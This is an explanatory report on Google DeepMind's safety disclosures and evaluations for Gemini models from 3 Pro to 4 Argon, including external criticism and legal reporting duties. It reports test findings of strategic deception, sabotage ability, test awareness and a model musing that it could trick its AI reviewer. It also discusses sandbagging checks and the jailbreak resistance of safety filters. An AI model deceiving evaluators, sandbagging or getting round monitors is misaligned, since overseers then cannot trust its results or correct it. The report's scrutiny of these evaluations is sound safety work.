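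The argument built on these scores is open to challenge. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined it as applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They object most to the premise that ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, which they say rests on little more than an analogy. They give two counterexamples in which a single bad change got past the normal controls without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

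Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers use for severe harm. Both the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike cases were also accidents, so they don't prove that a saboteur would succeed. But a saboteur may need only one change that looks like a mistake, so the CrowdStrike case weakens the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

Barrett and colleagues also found the test results only weak evidence that the model lacks these abilities in real use, because the tasks are narrow and the model might underperform on purpose. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim for the reviewers beforehand and had the chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing the argument at all, and said the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

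### What outsiders can and cannot check

The table shows which version of the model Google tested in each domain and whether readers can find out what result would have triggered an alert.

| Domain | Version tested | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Mostly an earlier version | Not met; value not stated |
| Cybersecurity | Final | Met; value not stated |
| Manipulation | Final and earlier versions | Not met; value not stated |
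| AI research | Final and earlier versions | Not met; value not stated |
| Misalignment | An earlier version | Pass marks in Phuong and colleagues |

The outside testers also worked on an earlier version. Google says its routine evaluations found no material change in capability between that version and the final one, but it doesn't give the results.

The report does not name the testers either. It calls them "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell how many groups worked on each domain. The UK parliamentarians had asked for this information in August. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post gave Google credit for publishing safety results with the model, but objected that named testers could at least confirm its account of their findings. In the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind said it was withholding details of its weapons scenarios to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to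 keep attack plans secret, but it hardly applies to the names of testers or the alert threshold for a persuasion study.

Google is equally vague about how it decided to release Gemini 3 Pro, saying only that the launch went through "internal decision making processes". For Deep Think, it had named its Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that reviewed the safety case.

On the other hand, Google DeepMind included unflattering findings about the model. Outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", and a greater ability to sabotage AI research than earlier Gemini models. Google also published excerpts in which the model seemed to realise that it was in an artificial setting. In one, it wrote that its instructions were "likely a test". In another, it wrote that its reviewer might be an AI that it could trick. It wrote "My trust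 in reality is fading" during training, when a situation seemed impossible.

Google's experts thought the deception could affect users in rare cases but was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. That conclusion depends on the tests Barrett and colleagues criticised, and on the model having performed as well as it could in them. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

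Google used automated checks for sandbagging in every domain and also read transcripts from the AI research and misalignment tests. It found no sandbagging. These checks are more useful if the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. By Google's measures, 99.98% of the reasoning was comprehensible and 99.85% was informative about the model's answers. Google had mostly avoided rewarding the model for the content of its reasoning during training, which gave it less incentive to disguise its thinking. This is reasonable evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was not hiding its abilities, but it is not the proof the reviewers wanted.

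## What Google published for later models, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4

Three months after its full report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google released a stronger version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's longer-reasoning mode, with no safety document. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, linked to Google's announcement on 12 February 2026. The announcement, which has the same title, reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but does not mention safety testing. Subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid plan, got the new mode the same day.

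Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card (another name for a model card). Given the "dramatic jump in capabilities", he wrote, it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". He also objected to incentives that expose companies to scrutiny for disclosing risks but let them avoid it by publishing nothing. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected an initial statement, then said the upgrade did not trigger the requirements of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Google added that it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them soon.

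The framework required a new assessment only after a meaningful gain, and Google could argue that higher puzzle scores don't make a model more dangerous. The new Deep Think turned out to run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet released. A week later, Google DeepMind reported a "full evaluation" of that model, mostly in Deep Think mode. So Google apparently did carry out the assessment it had called unnecessary, but it published the results after users already had the system.

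Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the critics had missed the point because anyone willing to build software that uses more computing time on each problem could already get results beyond Deep Think's. He thought companies should therefore estimate what each model could do with, say, $1,000 of computing and good software around it. If they did, releasing a mode like Deep Think would change little. Mowshowitz answered that working out how to spend the money well is much of the difficulty, so a company that packages the method makes it available to many more attackers. Brown had also assumed that Deep Think was the old model with better software, and his argument is much weaker for a new model.

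### The Gemini 3.1 Pro card

Google released the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) on 19 February. Fewer than three of its nine pages cover severe risks. In a table, Google gives a short result for each domain and concludes that the model reached no Critical Capability Level (CCL). For methods, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which came out too early to include results for the new model. One footnote still refers to the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite card, evidently because Google copied the footnote from there.

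On CBRN weapons, Google found the model's information "highly accurate and actionable", but not complete or detailed enough at the critical stages to reach the CCL. In cybersecurity, the model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and again crossed the alert threshold. Google gives no score for either domain. In the manipulation tests, the model raised the odds of changing someone's belief by a factor of up to 3.6 compared with material not produced by AI, the same maximum as Gemini 3 Pro. The model almost always solved three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but Google judged that it was below the alert threshold because its results on the other challenges were uneven.

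The AI research result is the most detailed. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, where 1 matches a good human solution. Google also disclosed Gemini 3 Pro's average, 1.04, which it had left out of that model's own report. On a task to speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google still placed the model below the alert threshold.

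That may be right, because the tasks are much simpler than real research. The script task, on which the model scored twice the human baseline, also raised the average a lot. If Google used the same five tasks as before, the other four averaged only about 1.09. But Google did not publish the threshold, so readers know only that it is above 1.27. The average had risen by 0.23 in three months, and another rise of that size would reach a threshold of 1.5. The safety buffer is much larger if the threshold is 3. Google can't reuse its earlier argument, which relied on low scores, for a model that beats the human reference.

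Mowshowitz called the summary "way better than nothing" but "rather unacceptable" for a possible frontier model, and thought it set a very poor precedent.

### The Flash models

Google published even less on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it released in May 2026. The model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was Google's most capable model overall. Google judged that the new model had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" relevant to severe risks, and was therefore unlikely to reach any CCL. It ran additional tests only in cybersecurity, where earlier models had crossed the alert threshold. It concluded that the model was below the cybersecurity CCL but gave no scores.

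The benchmark scores in the same card make that judgment less obvious. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at coding in a terminal (76.2% against 70.3%), multi-step work with software tools (83.6% against 78.2%) and financial analysis (57.9% against 43.0%), but did worse on abstract puzzles and academic questions. Coding and tool use are very important for automating AI research, yet Google reported no new results in that domain and didn't mention the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) it had added to the framework a month earlier.

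To find out how Google tests these models, a reader has to go from the Flash card to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, and then to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which predates both models. In July 2026, that was still the only report on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page. Google has since added cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash (dated 21 July), 3.7 Flash (13 August) and 3.8 Flash (2 September) to Google DeepMind's list of model cards. The list has no card for Gemini 3 Deep Think, although Gemini 2.5 Deep Think has one.

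| Model | Release | What Google published on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Summary in the card and a full report |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | Nothing at release |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Table of results in the card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Cyber verdict in the card; otherwise reliance on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 (general release) | Card and a full report |

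### The Gemini 4 Argon report

Google returned to full reports with Gemini 4 Argon. The model's *Safety & Security Report* has more than 90 pages, compared with 25 in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Its chapter on loss of control, which covers AI research and misalignment, is longer than the entire Gemini 3 Pro report.

Much of the extra length covers subjects Google had previously treated briefly or not at all. Eight pages cover how well the misuse protections work, including their resistance to jailbreaks, for which Google gave no figures in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google also assesses the model against the new TCLs, describes how it monitors the model, and examines how often the model games its instructions, cheats or oversteps its task. Each of the three misuse domains has a separate section on independent external testing.

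According to press coverage of the report, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCLs for biological weapons and cyber attacks. In August 2025, Google had said the same about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the CCL for CBRN weapons, but it changed its mind that November.

According to the same coverage, Argon completed all 12 simulated cyber attacks in Google's tests. Eleven months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had completed none of 13. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and the number of attempts affects the results, but test conditions alone can't explain a change from none to all. The main reason Google gave in 2025 for placing Gemini 3 Pro below the cyber CCL therefore doesn't apply to Argon.

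Argon's other reported result is 14 of 15 stealth and situational awareness challenges. Google may have used the same 15 challenges as for Gemini 3 Pro and again assumed success on the stealth challenge it left out. If so, Argon did too well on both stealth and situational awareness for Google to use Phuong and colleagues' argument that a model lacks the abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, and Google would need a different argument.

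Google's broader assessment of loss of control may supply one. It is more than ten pages long and includes a section on key assumptions, which outsiders should read first. Barrett and colleagues objected mainly to a premise about workplace oversight in the earlier argument, and better test results could not have fixed that problem.

Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". Measuring end-to-end acceleration is better than testing whether a model can speed up a script, because the CCLs concern research as a whole. But the result depends partly on what happens inside Google, so outsiders will find it harder to check than a benchmark score.

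### How a safety case supports release

For most earlier models, Google justified release mainly by arguing that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm. That argument is simple and holds even if every filter fails. Once Google can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it has to show that its protections make the remaining risk acceptable.

For misuse, a safety case of this kind has four steps. Google first has to identify the kinds of help that would matter to an attacker. It then has to show that its filters recognise requests for that help, which is the purpose of the coverage tests in the Argon report, and that attackers can't easily get around the filters, which is the purpose of the jailbreak tests. Finally, it has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

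Coverage and resistance to jailbreaks need separate tests because failures are not independent. Suppose an attacker needs help with ten steps and the filters block 90% of harmful requests. A jailbreak that works on the first step will often work on the next nine, so the chance of getting through all ten is much higher than the one in ten billion it would be if failures were independent. It is closer to the chance that the attacker finds one good jailbreak before Google notices and closes the account.

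Press coverage also carried the objection that Google had designed and graded its own tests. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* includes a reviewer's earlier, similar complaint about the framework in general. The sections on external testing partly answer the objection, since outsiders also tested the model in the misuse domains. Google also reported that it couldn't rule out two CCLs, which a company grading itself too generously would be unlikely to do.

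The objection applies more strongly to the protections. Google now has more reason to overrate its filters than to underrate the model's abilities, because the filters make the release acceptable. Unlike the chapters on the three misuse domains, the chapter on misuse safeguards has no separate section on external testing. Independent attempts to break the filters would be more useful to outsiders than another round of capability tests.

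### Early access for cyber defenders

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, and Kavukcuoglu wrote that it was "rolling out soon". *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported the same day that defenders would get it first. They got access through Google's Fairwind Program, which *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as a select group of trusted organisations and people who protect computer systems. Google said the model had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Everyone else got access on 13 October, when Google also published the report.

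The public therefore got the evidence together with the model, unlike with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The defenders had a 13-day head start, which makes sense because it lets them fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

But the defenders' version was also the more dangerous one. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that Google gave it to them without the cyber guardrails. A safety case based on filters does not cover such a release, because its safety depends on Google choosing the right people and keeping others out of their accounts. The framework's exception for trusted testers would apply only if the risk were acceptable even at the CCL. Google devotes about two pages of the Argon report to the Fairwind Program, and the public could not read them until early access ended.

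### What the law requires

By then Google also had legal duties to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report. The developer may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public.

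SB 53 therefore requires much less than the Argon report contains. A results table like the one in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card covers much of what the law requires, although that card does not mention outside evaluators. The law required a report on the Deep Think upgrade only if the upgrade was a new or substantially modified model. Google had taken a narrow view of a similar question under its own framework.

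The law also defines deployment, as UK parliamentarians had asked Google to do in 2025. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Defenders who use Argon to find flaws in hospital software are arguably users, so Google may have needed a transparency report by 30 September. A short card would have been enough. Google's list of cards shows only the date of the latest version, so Google could have published an earlier version.

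Google has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, a company gives the EU's AI Office a safety and security report on a model before placing it on the European market. It only has to publish a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for a hypothetical developer and marked up with the requirements of both the code and SB 53. It has sections on the contents of these reports, updates to them, and independent assessors.

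The EU rules may have influenced the Argon report. Its title is close to the code's term for model reports, whereas Google had called the previous one a "Frontier Safety Framework Report". The EU also gained the power to fine AI developers in August 2026, two months before Argon's general release. But there is no direct evidence that law or criticism caused the change, and the timing does not fit SB 53 well, because Google published the full Gemini 3 Pro report before that law took effect and the thin documents on Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro afterwards. A simpler explanation is the model itself, since Google needs only a few lines to report that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but many more pages to argue that a possibly dangerous one is safe to release.

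The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, came out before Argon. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, found that Google DeepMind and four other companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Google's framework lacks all three. The institute credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, and Google's framework makes no such commitment.
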